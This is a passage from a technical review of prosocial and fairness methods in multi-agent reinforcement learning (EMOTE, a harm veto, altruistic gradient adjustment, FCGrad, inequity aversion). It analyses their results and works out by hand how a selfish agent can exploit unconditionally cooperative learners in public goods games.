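Senadeera and colleagues used EMOTE to supply the inferred rewards in the sympathy framework and tested it in two adversarial games. The learner collects pellets, but if the other agent harms it, the learner loses 50 points and the game ends. The learner can press a button to temporarily reverse the roles and earn 10 points for harming the other agent. In the first game, the other agent also collects pellets. In the second, it only tries to harm the learner.

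The table shows results from the version published in 2024, in which Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues tested two forms of the imagination network. One translates the scene piece by piece and the other as a whole. The last row gives results for hand-written rules that replace the network, swapping the agents' pellets and hiding the button. Harm is the rate at which the learner harmed the other agent.

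| Learner | Game 1: harm | Game 1: wins | Game 2: harm | Game 2: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Original sympathy framework | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| EMOTE, piece by piece | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| EMOTE, whole scene | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.33 |

The margins of error are as large as 0.15, so many of the smaller differences may be due to chance. In the first game, EMOTE reduced harm with little loss in wins. The original framework did badly there because it failed to infer that the other agent dislikes being harmed.

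In the second game, the selfish learner won 73 per cent of the time and the EMOTE learners won 44 and 47 per cent. Consideration for an attacker therefore reduced the learner's wins by more than a third. This may be because a considerate learner uses the button less readily against its attacker. It may also have given weight to the attacker's goal of harming it.

These results come closer to showing exploitation than those of the cat experiment, but they don't establish it. The win rates show what the learner lost, but not whether the attacker gained. The attacker also followed a fixed policy, so it couldn't learn to take advantage of the learner's restraint. Senadeera and colleagues leave to future work games in which all the agents learn.

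### A veto in place of a weight

When an agent weighs its own reward against harm to others at a fixed exchange rate, a large enough reward can justify any harm. In the earlier example with s = 0.5, the agent chose the considerate action, but it would choose the selfish one if that action were worth 20 to it instead of 10. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) avoids this with a veto. The agent learns to score each action from 0 to 1 by how acceptable it is for the people affected, taking into account whether the agent can still help them later. It may choose only actions that score at least 0.5, or the highest-scoring ones if none does. It uses its own reward only to choose among the permitted actions.

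In Balogh's main test world, people ask for water, which may be poisoned, and the agent has two steps to serve each request. A poisoning scores 0 and a missed request 0.2, whether or not the agent would mind being thirsty. This removes the need for the golden-rule assumption, but the designer has to define the harms in advance, which Bussmann and colleagues wanted to avoid. The guarantees also apply only to small worlds that the designer fully specifies.

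Balogh reports no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. But the people in this world ask for water at random, and the veto doesn't depend on how they treat the agent. Someone who made a new request as soon as the agent had served the last one could take up about half its time, because the agent can delay each request by only one step.

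## Altruistic gradient adjustment

Most of the methods described so far change an agent's reward or learning target. *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced altruistic gradient adjustment (AgA), which instead changes the direction of each learning step. AgA starts from the direction that is best for the group and adds a correction made up of each agent's own gradient and a term based on curvature. Li and colleagues wanted to reconcile individual and collective goals without designing a social reward by hand.

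### A game as a set of losses

The method uses the description of games in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018). Each player i controls some parameters wᵢ, such as the weights of a neural network, and has a loss ℓᵢ that depends on every player's parameters. For a reinforcement learner, the loss is the negative of its expected return. The losses must be smooth enough to have a slope and a curvature everywhere.

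The individual gradient ξ lists the slope of each player's loss in that player's own parameters:

ξ = (∂ℓ₁/∂w₁, …, ∂ℓₙ/∂wₙ)

Selfish learners all take small steps against this gradient. Li and colleagues call the game a differentiable mixed-motive game if lowering one player's loss can conflict with lowering another's or the group's. They add a collective loss ℓ_c, usually the sum of the individual losses, with its own gradient:

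ξ_c = (∂ℓ_c/∂w₁, …, ∂ℓ_c/∂wₙ)

The first test was a two-player public goods game. Each player has a budget of 1 and puts some of it into a pot, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and splits equally. Each extra unit a player contributes lowers their own payoff by 0.25 but raises the pair's total by 0.5. If the players adjust their contributions directly, every entry of ξ is 0.25 and every entry of ξ_c is −0.5. Steps against ξ lower contributions to zero, which gives the pair a total of 2, while steps against ξ_c raise them to the full budget, which gives a total of 3.

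### Curvature and fixed points

The Hessian H is a table of the rates at which each slope changes as each parameter changes, including how one player's slope changes when another player's parameters change. The Hessian of the collective loss, H_c, is symmetric because all its entries come from a single function, but a Hessian built from separate losses may not be. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) calls H the Jacobian.

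At a fixed point the gradient is zero, so learning stops. The point is stable if the loss curves upwards in every direction, like the bottom of a bowl, because learners that drift slightly away will return. It is unstable if the loss curves downwards in every direction. At a saddle the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, and Balduzzi and colleagues leave that case to future work.

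A stable fixed point of the collective loss is locally the best outcome for the group, but individual players may still gain by moving away from it.

### Consensus and symplectic adjustment

When players have separate losses, gradient learners can cycle instead of converging. Suppose one player sets x to minimize xy and the other sets y to minimize −xy. The individual gradient is (y, −x), which is always at right angles to the line from the origin to (x, y). With very small steps, the players circle the game's equilibrium at (0, 0) forever.

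Mescheder and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2017, consensus adjustment. It adds the slope of ½|ξ|², half the squared length of the gradient, which is zero at any fixed point. The update becomes

ξ + λHᵀξ

In the circling game, Hᵀξ is (x, y). Moving against it leads straight to the origin, so the players spiral inwards.

However, the gradient is also zero at a maximum of the loss. If a single player has the loss −x²/2, its worst outcome is x = 0. Ordinary gradient descent moves the player away from this point, but consensus adjustment with λ above 1 moves it towards the point.

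Balduzzi and colleagues avoided this by splitting the Hessian into a symmetric part S = ½(H + Hᵀ) and an antisymmetric part A = ½(H − Hᵀ). If A is zero, the players are in effect descending a single function and don't circle. If S is zero, they circle as in the example. Symplectic adjustment therefore uses only the antisymmetric part:

ξ + λAᵀξ

This has the same effect as consensus adjustment in the circling game but does not affect the learner on the hill. In games that mix both kinds of behaviour, the sign of λ also has to be right, or the correction can pull learners towards unstable points.

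Both methods look for stable points of the individual losses, which in a social dilemma may be points where everyone defects. Li and colleagues also object that such methods can make a player act against its own interest for the sake of stability.

### The altruistic update

Altruistic gradient adjustment applies the consensus idea to the collective loss and adds the individual gradient:

ξ_c + λ(ξ + H_cᵀξ_c)

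All players then step against the result. The first term lowers the group's loss, and ξ lowers each player's own loss if λ is positive. The last term, written κ below, is the gradient of ½|ξ_c|², so moving against it leads towards a fixed point of the collective loss. Symplectic adjustment would add nothing here because H_c has no antisymmetric part.

The user sets the size of λ, called the alignment parameter, and the program works out its sign at every step:

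sign of λ = sign of ⟨ξ_c, κ⟩ × (⟨ξ, κ⟩ + |κ|²)

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is positive when two vectors are less than 90 degrees apart. The first factor is positive near a stable point of the collective loss and negative near an unstable one. The second factor is positive if the whole correction, ξ + κ, is less than 90 degrees from κ.

A negative λ reverses the individual gradient, so that part of the update pushes each player to do worse for itself. Suppose the collective loss is x²/2, so the group does best at x = 0, while the player who sets x always gains by lowering it. If the slope of that player's loss is 1 and λ has size 1, the update works out as follows:

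| Position x | ξ_c | ξ | κ | Sign of λ | Adjusted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | + | 2 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | − | −1 |

From 0.5 the player moves down quickly, which is the direction both it and the group prefer. From −0.5 it would prefer to keep going down, but the negative λ moves it back up, faster than the collective gradient alone would. The individual gradient therefore speeds up the approach to the group's optimum from both sides, without shifting the outcome towards the player's preference as a weighted compromise between ξ and ξ_c would. Close to x = 0, ξ_c and κ approach zero but the individual gradient stays at 1, so a large λ can make the player jump back and forth across the optimum.

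To support their claim that AgA respects individual interests, Li and colleagues use a two-player game whose rewards are built from sines and cosines. Selfish learning and the two older adjustments got stuck at poor points. Players following the plain collective gradient reached the highest part of the collective reward surface, but player 1's reward rose and fell along the way. With AgA, the players got there more slowly, but player 1's reward stayed high. This was one path from one starting point, so it shows only that the method can take a route that suits both players.

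### The corollary and its gaps

The theoretical result concerns the angle between the update and κ. Li and colleagues state that if the sign of λ follows the rule, AgA makes this angle no larger than it is for the plain collective gradient near a stable fixed point of the collective loss, and no smaller near an unstable one. Near a stable point, moving against κ leads to that point, so a smaller angle should make the approach more direct. Near an unstable point, a larger angle should help players move away from it.

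Even if correct, this claim describes only the direction of a single step near certain points. It doesn't establish that the players will reach the best outcome, or that any individual player will be better off. It also assumes that all players follow the update, so it doesn't cover a partner that learns selfishly.

The proof is based on how the angle initially changes as λ moves away from zero. It therefore applies only to very small values of λ, whereas the main experiments used λ = 100.

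The proof also wrongly ignores the effect of λ on the length of the adjusted gradient. The angle between two vectors depends on their lengths as well as their inner product. For example, if ξ_c = (1, 1), ξ = (4, 1) and the collective loss has curvature 1 in the first direction and 3 in the second, then κ = (1, 3) and the rule gives a positive λ. With λ = 1, the adjusted gradient is (6, 5), which is about 32 degrees from κ, compared with about 27 degrees for the plain collective gradient. The angle grows even for very small positive values of λ.

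The same shortcut is harmless in symplectic adjustment because Aᵀξ is always at right angles to ξ, so a small correction barely changes the length of ξ. The altruistic correction is not always at right angles to ξ, so the sign rule is better treated as a rule of thumb justified by the experiments.

### The public goods game

In the public goods game, Li and colleagues ran each method from 50 random starting points for at most 100 steps, with λ = 1. The table gives the pair's average total with its 95 per cent confidence interval. Roesch and colleagues' selfishness-level method adds the group's welfare to each player's own reward.

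| Method | Total (maximum 3) | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic gradient adjustment | 2.90 ± 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Plain collective gradient | 2.81 ± 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Selfishness level | 2.68 ± 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Selfish learning | 2.32 ± 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Symplectic adjustment | 2.31 ± 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Consensus adjustment | 2.31 ± 0.04 | 0.93 |
| Social value orientation | 2.16 ± 0.03 | 0.93 |

These totals mean that agents contributed on average 90 per cent of the budget with AgA, 81 per cent with the collective gradient and 32 per cent with selfish learning. The difference between AgA and the collective gradient is small but hard to explain by chance.

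The difference probably reflects how quickly each method approaches full contribution. Higher contributions always raise the total payoff in this game, so the collective gradient also points towards full contribution from everywhere, but the runs ended before either method reached it. The corollary doesn't help explain the difference, because the collective loss never levels off within the budget and so has no fixed point there.

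A simple calculation suggests where the speed comes from. If the players adjusted their contributions directly, the collective loss would have no curvature, the sign rule would give zero, and AgA would be identical to the collective gradient. The results differed, so each player's parameter must determine its contribution through some curved function. Suppose it is the logistic function, a common choice for keeping a number between 0 and 1, and both players contribute 0.2. Then, for each player:

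- the collective gradient is −0.08;
- the individual gradient is 0.04;
- κ is about 0.004;
- λ is negative, so the adjusted gradient is −0.08 − 0.044 = −0.124.

Reversing the individual gradient makes the push towards contributing about one and a half times as strong. The same happens at a contribution of 0.8, and λ is negative for almost every other pair of contributions too. Under this assumption, much of the method's advantage comes from reversing each player's individual gradient, and the plain collective gradient with a higher learning rate would do about as well.

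The extra terms also take time to compute. The program calculates κ directly, with computation that grows only in proportion to the number of parameters, rather than building the full table of curvatures, which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. A step still took 0.74 milliseconds, 2.74 times as long as a step of selfish learning. Over the 50 runs, the method took 1,035 milliseconds in total, compared with 910 for the collective gradient. Li and colleagues call their method the most efficient because it needed fewer steps, 1,389 compared with 3,252.

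### Cleanup and Harvest

Li and colleagues trained groups of five agents with PPO, for 20 million steps in Cleanup and 10 million in Harvest. They first tried AgA with λ at 0.1, 1, 100 and 1,000, then used the best value, 100, to compare it with other methods. Each result comes from three random seeds.

In Cleanup, AgA agents reached an average collective return of 105.15, about 56 per cent more than the second-best method, selfishness level. That total is only about 21 points per agent in a 1,000-step episode. In Harvest, AgA scored 33.55 more than the next best method, social value orientation. The paper's chart for Harvest runs from 500 to 750, so the gain is roughly 5 to 7 per cent.

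Rewards were also slightly more equal under AgA. On a scale where 1 means equal returns, its agents scored 0.959 in Cleanup (standard deviation 0.011), compared with 0.948 (standard deviation 0.013) for the plain collective gradient and 0.841 for selfish learners. With only three seeds, the difference between AgA and the plain collective gradient could be noise.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the altruistic update, because the methods didn't all optimize the same thing. For AgA and consensus adjustment, the collective objective in these two games was

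Σ [rᵢ − α(1 − arctan(sum of the others' rewards / rᵢ))]

where α is a constant, unrelated to the envy weight. With five agents, the arctan terms add up to 6.63 if everyone earns the same and 6.28 if one agent earns everything, so the formula gives the group a bonus for equality. Social value orientation had a similar term in each agent's own reward. Li and colleagues do not report adding one for the plain collective gradient or the selfishness-level method. If those two lacked it, AgA's lead over them may come partly from the different objective, although it was meant to show the benefit of a different update.

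The bonus probably doesn't fully explain AgA's results, because consensus adjustment also had it and did worse than AgA in both games. Running the plain collective gradient on the same objective would have settled the question.

The comparison with selfish learning is also confounded, because each selfish learner had its own policy while the agents under every other method shared one. A shared policy learns from the experience of all five agents, and any improvement reaches all of them at once. Some of the gap between selfish agents and the rest may therefore come from policy sharing rather than altruism.

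To test the sign rule, Li and colleagues ran AgA without it, presumably leaving λ positive throughout. In the second half of training, the collective return improved less than with the full method. This suggests that the sign matters, but it doesn't confirm the explanation based on fixed points. At λ = 100, the individual gradient has a hundred times the weight of the collective one, so if λ is always positive, the update is largely selfish, apart from the curvature term. Reversing the individual gradient some of the time could by itself explain why the full method did better.

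PPO also gives only a rough estimate of the curvature. Its loss has the correct gradient at the current policy, but its second derivatives leave out how changing the policy affects the states agents reach later. The κ in these experiments is therefore not exactly the κ defined in the theory.

### A StarCraft battle with individual rewards

The largest test used a battle from the video game StarCraft II, in which ten units fight a larger army controlled by the game's built-in AI. In the usual research version, all ten share one reward. Li and colleagues instead rewarded each unit for the damage it dealt and penalized it for dying, so a unit could gain by staying safe or by chasing its own targets. One of the ten is a medical aircraft that heals the others and cannot attack, so its own reward is never above zero and its only selfish incentive is to survive.

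AgA won 92.64 per cent of battles, again with three seeds and λ = 100. Li and colleagues report that this is 23.61 per cent higher than the runner-up, the selfishness-level method. The runner-up's win rate would be about 69 per cent if they meant percentage points, or 75 per cent if they meant a relative increase. Without the sign rule, agents improved just as quickly at first but levelled off at a lower win rate.

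The selfish agents were at a disadvantage here as well, because they had separate networks and an independent version of PPO, while the other methods used a version that trains the agents together. Li and colleagues measured only victories, so the results don't show whether individual units did better for themselves. They also didn't test whether the modified battle is a social dilemma as defined in the first section.

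### Central training

All agents in these experiments used the same method, and a central program trained them together. The update depends on this setup more than the earlier methods do. H_c includes entries for how one agent's parameters affect the gradient with respect to another's, so computing κ exactly requires access to every agent's parameters. The sign of λ also comes from inner products over the whole group, and every agent uses the same sign.

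An inequity-averse agent needs only to observe the others' rewards, whereas AgA uses a group-wide calculation. To use AgA among strangers, an agent would have to approximate that calculation from what it can observe. Li and colleagues did not test a group with a selfish learner in it. They say their main concern is reaching stable points of the collective objective, and they leave a closer study of individual objectives to future work.

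### Gradients that conflict

In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, Kim and Sycara (2025) criticized AgA for focusing on the stability of the collective objective instead of directly addressing conflicts between the two gradients. They also pointed out that it requires extra computation and guarantees neither steady improvement nor fairness. Their alternative, FCGrad, does not need curvature information.

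Each agent estimates its own expected return and the group's average return, and calculates a gradient for each. These gradients point uphill, towards higher returns. If their inner product is positive or zero, the agent follows a weighted average of the two:

(1 − c) × individual gradient + c × collective gradient

The weight c (β in the paper) was 0.5 to 0.8 in the experiments. If the inner product is negative, the gradients conflict. The agent then takes the gradient for whichever return is lower and removes the part that would reduce the other return.

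Suppose an agent's individual gradient is (1, 0) and its collective gradient is (−1, 2). If the agent earns less than the average, it moves along (0.8, 0.4), which raises its own return and leaves the average unchanged for a small enough step. If it earns more than the average, it moves along (0, 2), which raises the average without lowering its own return.

Kim and Sycara prove that a small FCGrad step never lowers the agent's own return or the average return, but their proof updates one agent and holds the others fixed. They conclude that all agents improve when all use the method, but this doesn't follow. For example, a step that raises one agent's return by 3 and lowers its partner's by 1 also raises the average, so the individual and average gradients agree and FCGrad allows the step.

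They also prove that every agent's return converges to the average, provided that conflicts keep recurring until the gap closes, a condition they acknowledge may not hold in practice. The proof further assumes that the gradient left after the removal never becomes too small. This assumption fails when the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, because removing the conflicting part leaves nothing. That always happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma of the first section, where each player has a single probability of cooperating, so both players stay where they started.

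Large networks have many parameters, so exact opposition is much less likely. Kim and Sycara tested FCGrad in three games with built-in advantages, using four random seeds. In their version of Coins, 15 of every 16 coins had the green agent's colour. In Cleanup and Harvest, two of the four agents always started closer to the apples. The table shows the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents earn the same and higher when returns are less equal.

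| Method | Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |
| Weighted average only | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| Altruistic gradient adjustment | 0.238 | 0.331 | 0.123 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.122 | 0.536 | 0.087 |
| Collective gradient | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Selfish learning | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |

FCGrad also gave the poorest agent a higher return than any other method in all three games. In Cleanup, its average return was close to that of the collective gradient, which made one agent do most of the cleaning while another took most of the apples. The Gini coefficient is less informative by itself, because inequity-averse agents had the most equal returns in Harvest, but those returns were low. Agents that always follow the weighted average and ignore conflicts (second row) achieved much of the gain in fairness in Coins and Cleanup.

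Equalising returns can reduce their total. If each agent in Coins takes only its own colour, the green agent earns 15 and the red agent earns 1 for every 16 coins. If all coins are collected, the returns are equal only when the red agent takes an average of 3.5 of the green coins, each of which reduces the green agent's return by a penalty of 2. Each agent then earns 4.5, and the total falls from 16 to 9.

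In this study, AgA largely failed to learn in Cleanup, and in Harvest it did better than selfish learning but worse than FCGrad. This doesn't directly contradict the results of Li and colleagues, because Kim and Sycara had each agent compute the update and the sign of λ separately, and defined the collective return as a plain average with no bonus for equality. The version that worked used central training and a shared policy, and the method may depend on them.

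FCGrad requires agents to share their rewards but not their parameters, so a single agent could use it among unfamiliar agents that report their rewards honestly. Kim and Sycara tested it only in groups where every agent used it. An agent that falls behind gives priority to its own return, which offers some protection, but it still avoids steps that would lower the average return. In the one-parameter Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that starts by cooperating half the time would therefore keep doing so with a partner that always defects.

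## One selfish player against each method

Few of the studies described so far report what a selfish agent earns among agents that care about others. This can be worked out by hand in the small public goods game in which Li and colleagues first tested altruistic gradient adjustment (AgA). In their test both players used the same method, whereas here player 2 is selfish and player 1 uses each method in turn.

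Each player starts with 1 unit and contributes an amount aᵢ between 0 and 1. Player i then earns

xᵢ = 1 − aᵢ + 0.75(a₁ + a₂)

A contributed unit returns 0.75 to each player, so it costs the contributor 0.25 and gives the partner 0.75. If the players contribute everything or nothing, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma:

| Public goods game | Partner contributes | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.75, 1.75 |
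| Keep | 1.75, 0.75 | 1, 1 |

A selfish player contributes nothing, whatever the other player does.

### Reward mixing and empathy

With a prosocial weight w, player 1 maximises (1 − w)x₁ + w x₂. Each unit it contributes changes this utility by

−0.25(1 − w) + 0.75w = w − 0.25

The result does not depend on the partner's contribution, so if w is above 0.25, the agent contributes everything with any partner. Against a selfish one, it earns 0.75 and the partner earns 1.75. This is exploitation in the strict sense, because the agent would have earned 1 if both had kept their units, and the partner would have earned only 1.5 if both had contributed.

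The agent has no reason to stop giving, because at w = 0.5 its utility is 1.25 when the partner exploits it and only 1 when both players keep everything. The pair's total is also higher under exploitation, at 2.5 instead of 2. Peysakhovich and Lerer kept w at or below 0.5, which protects the pair's total but doesn't prevent the agent from being exploited.

Empathic Q-learning gives the same result only under the idealised assumption that the agent can imagine receiving its partner's payoff and estimates it correctly. The agent then maximises s x₁ + (1 − s)x₂, and each unit it contributes changes this by 0.75 − s. It contributes everything if s is below 0.75, just like an agent with w = 1 − s. In Bussmann and colleagues' original method, however, concern for the other enters only through the next state. A one-shot game has no next state, so the formula reduces to s times the agent's own payoff,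 and the agent contributes nothing at any s above 0.

Misjudging the partner's gain changes the threshold for s. An agent that estimates the gain at half its true value contributes if s is below 0.6, while one that estimates it at twice its true value contributes if s is below about 0.86. In both cases, the decision does not depend on what the partner contributes.

Bussmann and colleagues also suggest considering only the other agent's negative rewards. An agent that did this would keep its unit, because no payoff in this game is negative. A selfish partner could not exploit it, but two of these agents would earn only 1 each.

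### Altruistic gradient adjustment

For player 1, the slope of the individual loss is 0.25 and the slope of the collective loss is −0.5. The collective loss has no curvature, so that part of the AgA update is zero. For each unit of learning rate, a step changes the contribution by

0.5 − 0.25λ

| Alignment parameter λ | Change in contribution | Where the agent ends up |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | +25.5 | Contributes everything |
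| 0 | +0.5 | Contributes everything |
| 1 | +0.25 | Contributes everything |
| 2 | 0 | Stays where it started |
| 100 | −24.5 | Contributes nothing |

If λ is below 2, a selfish partner can exploit the agent just as it exploits a reward-mixing one. Li and colleagues used λ = 1 in this game. At that value, player 1's contribution rises exactly as fast as a selfish learner's falls. If both start at 0.5, each initially earns 1.25. The total contribution stays at 1, but player 1 ends up contributing all of it, so player 1's payoff falls to 0.75 and the selfish learner's rises to 1.75.

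The method's sign rule does not constrain λ here. It requires a certain product containing λ to be zero or positive, and without curvature that product is always zero. The theoretical guarantee doesn't apply either, because it concerns the angle between the update and the curvature term, which is zero here and so has no direction.

Li and colleagues used λ = 100 in Cleanup, Harvest and StarCraft. This value would therefore make the agent completely selfish or completely generous, depending on a sign that the rule does not specify. Their published algorithm sets λ to zero in this case, so the agent follows the plain collective gradient and contributes everything.

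A neural network would probably use a curved function to set its contribution. With the logistic function assumed in the previous section, λ is almost always negative, which makes the agent contribute sooner. If player 1 contributes 0.2 and player 2 almost nothing, the adjusted gradient at λ = −100 is about −4.5, compared with −0.08 for the collective gradient alone. A larger λ would then only speed up the exploitation.

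Kim and Sycara's alternative, FCGrad, leaves the agent's contribution unchanged, as it did in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that starts by contributing 0.5 earns 0.875 against a selfish partner, which earns 1.375. The partner exploits the agent in the strict sense, by earning more than 1.5, only if the agent starts above two-thirds.

### Inequity aversion and matching

If player 1 is inequity-averse, each extra unit it contributes lowers its material payoff by 0.25. When it contributes less than its partner, it is ahead by the difference, so an extra unit also reduces its guilt by β. When it contributes more, an extra unit adds α in envy. An agent with β above 0.25 therefore does best by matching its partner's contribution.

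Against a selfish partner, the agent contributes nothing and both players earn 1. Cooperation collapses, but neither player exploits the other.

The thresholds for w and β are both 0.25 because contributing a unit lowers the agent's own reward by that amount, but guilt applies only while the agent's reward is higher than the others'.

Matching can also keep two inequity-averse agents from cooperating even though both would like to, because they can match each other at any level, including zero. A prosocial agent with w above 0.25 solves this problem by contributing everything regardless of what its partner does, which leads an inequity-averse partner to do the same.

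The players also choose at the same time, so an inequity-averse agent has to guess what its partner will do. If it expects the partner to contribute everything with probability p and nothing otherwise, it contributes when

p > (0.25 + α)/(α + β)

With α = 1 and β = 0.6, two of the values Fehr and Schmidt use for people, p must be above 0.78. An agent that wrongly trusts a selfish partner earns 0.75 in that round.

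Agents with the later fairness preferences also differ in how they respond to a selfish partner. An agent with the social value orientation of McKee and colleagues and a 45° target keeps its unit, because contributing would lower its payoff and make the outcome less equal. With a 90° target and a strong enough preference, it contributes everything. An agent with the combined preference of Wei and colleagues, with w = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2, defected against a defector in the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma. Here its payoff cannot fall below 0.75, so it contributes everything, which gives it a utility of 1.38 instead of 1.

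### Free-riding in a group of three

In a larger group, guilty agents can keep cooperating with each other while a selfish agent benefits. Suppose three players have 1 unit each, and each unit contributed returns 0.6 to every player. They earn 1.8 each if all contribute and 1 each if none do.

Two of the players have β = 0.9 and no envy, and the third is selfish. If the two guilty agents contribute, they earn 1.2 each and the selfish player earns 2.2. A guilty agent that stopped contributing would earn 1.6, but it would be 1 ahead of the other guilty agent. Its guilt would be 0.9/2 × 1 = 0.45, which would reduce its utility to 1.15. This is less than the 1.2 it gets by contributing, so it keeps contributing.

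This is free-riding rather than exploitation, because the contributors still earn more than 1. It also requires the contributors to feel almost no envy. The selfish player earns 1 more than each contributor, so a contributor's utility is 1.2 − α/2. If α is above 0.1, this falls below 1.15 and the agent stops contributing. The remaining guilty agent would earn only 0.6 by contributing alone, so it stops too, and all three players earn 1.

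Guilt with a weight below 1 cannot lead to strict exploitation in a stable outcome of this kind of game. Let q be the return to each player from one contributed unit, n the number of players and m the number who contribute everything. Even without envy, a contributor continues only if

q + β(m − 1)/(n − 1) ≥ 1

If at least one player contributes nothing, m is at most n − 1. With β below 1, the condition then requires q to exceed 1/m. Each contributor therefore earns qm, which is more than the 1 it would have earned if nobody had contributed.

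Agents that learn from the group's total payoff have no such protection. If q is 0.4, two contributors earn 0.8 each and a selfish player earns 1.8, whereas all three would earn 1.2 if everyone contributed. Guilty agents with β = 0.9 would stop contributing, because the left side of the condition is only 0.85. Agents that count everyone's payoff equally would keep contributing, because the group gets back 1.2 for each unit they put in.

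### How many selfish players end cooperation

Fehr and Schmidt give a general threshold for inequity-averse players. A player with q + β below 1 never contributes, because guilt doesn't make up for the cost even when everyone else contributes. Let k be the number of these players. If

k/(n − 1) > q/2

then the only equilibrium is the one in which nobody contributes.

The proof considers whichever player makes the smallest positive contribution. At least k players contribute nothing, so at most n − k − 1 others contribute as much as this player or more. Each unit it contributes costs 1 − q, adds envy towards the players who contribute nothing and relieves guilt towards the rest. The change in its utility is at most

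−(1 − q) + β(n − k − 1)/(n − 1) − αk/(n − 1)

When α is at least as large as β and β is below 1, this is negative whenever k is above the threshold. The player does better by contributing nothing, so no equilibrium with positive contributions exists.

| Players | Return to each per unit | Selfish players that rule out cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 2 |
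| 10 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 1 |

All of these settings except the three-player game come from experiments that Fehr and Schmidt reviewed. They write that one selfish player was enough in all of those experiments except the ones with ten players. The groups of four with a return of 0.75 are another exception, because one selfish player gives k/(n − 1) = 0.33, which is less than q/2 = 0.375.

People who feel some guilt, but not enough to contribute, also count towards k. With a return of 0.5, this includes anyone with β below 0.5. In Fehr and Schmidt's assumed distribution, 40 per cent of people have a β above 0.5, so only 2.56 per cent of randomly drawn groups of four contain nobody who counts towards k.

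The three-player example seems to contradict this result, because one selfish player should be enough to end cooperation there. But the theorem assumes that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, and the two guilty agents feel no envy at all. Fehr and Schmidt also show when cooperation can survive alongside free-riders. Every other player j must satisfy

k/(n − 1) < (q + βⱼ − 1)/(αⱼ + βⱼ)

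For the three-player example this gives α < 0.1, the same limit as the direct calculation. Designers can choose weights that would be unusual in people, and the guilty agents of Hughes and colleagues had no envy. Removing envy lets cooperation survive a free-rider, but the agents then accept earning much less than the free-rider.

These results also depend on how strongly players react to small inequalities. In a rival model by Bolton and Ockenfels, players lose almost no utility from a very small inequality, so a contributor can always gain by giving slightly less than the others. That model therefore rules out contributions in any group, even one without selfish players. Fehr and Schmidt point out that Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) observed groups in which some people kept contributing more than others, which fits the Fehr-Schmidt model better.

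### Why unconditional concern invites exploitation

Reward mixing, idealised empathy and AgA with λ below 2 lead to the same outcome because the agent's incentive to contribute never depends on its partner's contribution. Contributing becomes a dominant choice, one that is best whatever the partner does. The partner then receives 0.75 from the agent whether or not it contributes.

In the simultaneous game, a selfish partner keeps its unit anyway. If it chooses first and the helper can see its choice, its incentives depend on the type of helper. An inequity-averse helper with β above 0.25 will match whatever the selfish player contributes. For each unit it contributes, the selfish player then loses 0.25 and gains 0.75 from the helper's matching unit, so it contributes everything and both earn 1.5. A helper with a prosocial weight above 0.25 contributes whatever the selfish player does, so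 the selfish player exploits it by keeping its unit, which earns 1.75 instead of 1.5.

People also seem to make their help conditional. Fehr and Schmidt cite experiments by Watabe and colleagues (1996) and Hayashi and colleagues (1998) in which one person moved first in a Prisoner's Dilemma. First movers cooperated much more often than people who chose at the same time. Second movers often cooperated if the first mover had, but almost never after a defection.

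Altruism, defined as valuing any increase in another's payoff, can explain why people contribute to a public good or give money to a stranger. But Fehr and Schmidt argue that it can't explain why people reject low offers in the ultimatum game, since rejection leaves both players with less. It also can't explain why the same people contribute much more when they can punish free-riders.

The argument applies less directly when the value of helping depends on what the partner does. In the Stag Hunt, for example, hunting the stag alone may do too little good to justify what the player gives up.

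### What the one-shot game leaves out

When players meet repeatedly and remember earlier rounds, mutual cooperation can become an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as Peysakhovich and Lerer note. Suppose a selfish player's partner will stop contributing for good after one defection. If the selfish player defects, it gains 0.25 now and loses 0.5 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good for it if the chance of another round is always at least one-third. If its partner contributes regardless, it loses nothing later by defecting, so repetition gives it no reason to cooperate.

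An altruistic agent that plans ahead might withhold its contribution to teach its partner to cooperate. At w = 0.5, each round of withholding lowers its utility from 1.25 to 1, so an agent that considers only the current round would never do it. Each later round of mutual contribution raises its utility from 1.25 to 1.5, so withholding is worthwhile if the partner then cooperates for more rounds than the agent withheld.

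Punishment changes the effect of envy. Suppose that after seeing the contributions, player 1 can give up 0.2 for every 1 it takes from player 2. If player 1 contributed and player 2 kept its unit, their payoffs are 0.75 and 1.75. Player 1 can give up 0.25 to take 1.25, which leaves both with 0.5. An agent with α above 0.25 will do this, because the reduction in envy outweighs the loss. A selfish player 2 that expects the punishment will contribute, because it earns 1.5 by contributing and 0.5 by keeping its unit. An agent with a prosocial weight would not punish, because punishment lowers both payoffs.

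Fehr and Schmidt's model also describes only the outcomes people settle into after several rounds, so its prediction that nobody is exploited may not hold while an agent is still learning. Suppose a guilty agent has learned to contribute everything among other guilty agents and then meets a selfish one. Without envy, the slope of its utility is −0.25 whenever it contributes more than its partner, so with a learning rate of 0.01 it takes 400 steps to stop contributing. During that time, it earns an average of 0.875 per step, about 50 less in total than if it had kept its unit from the start.

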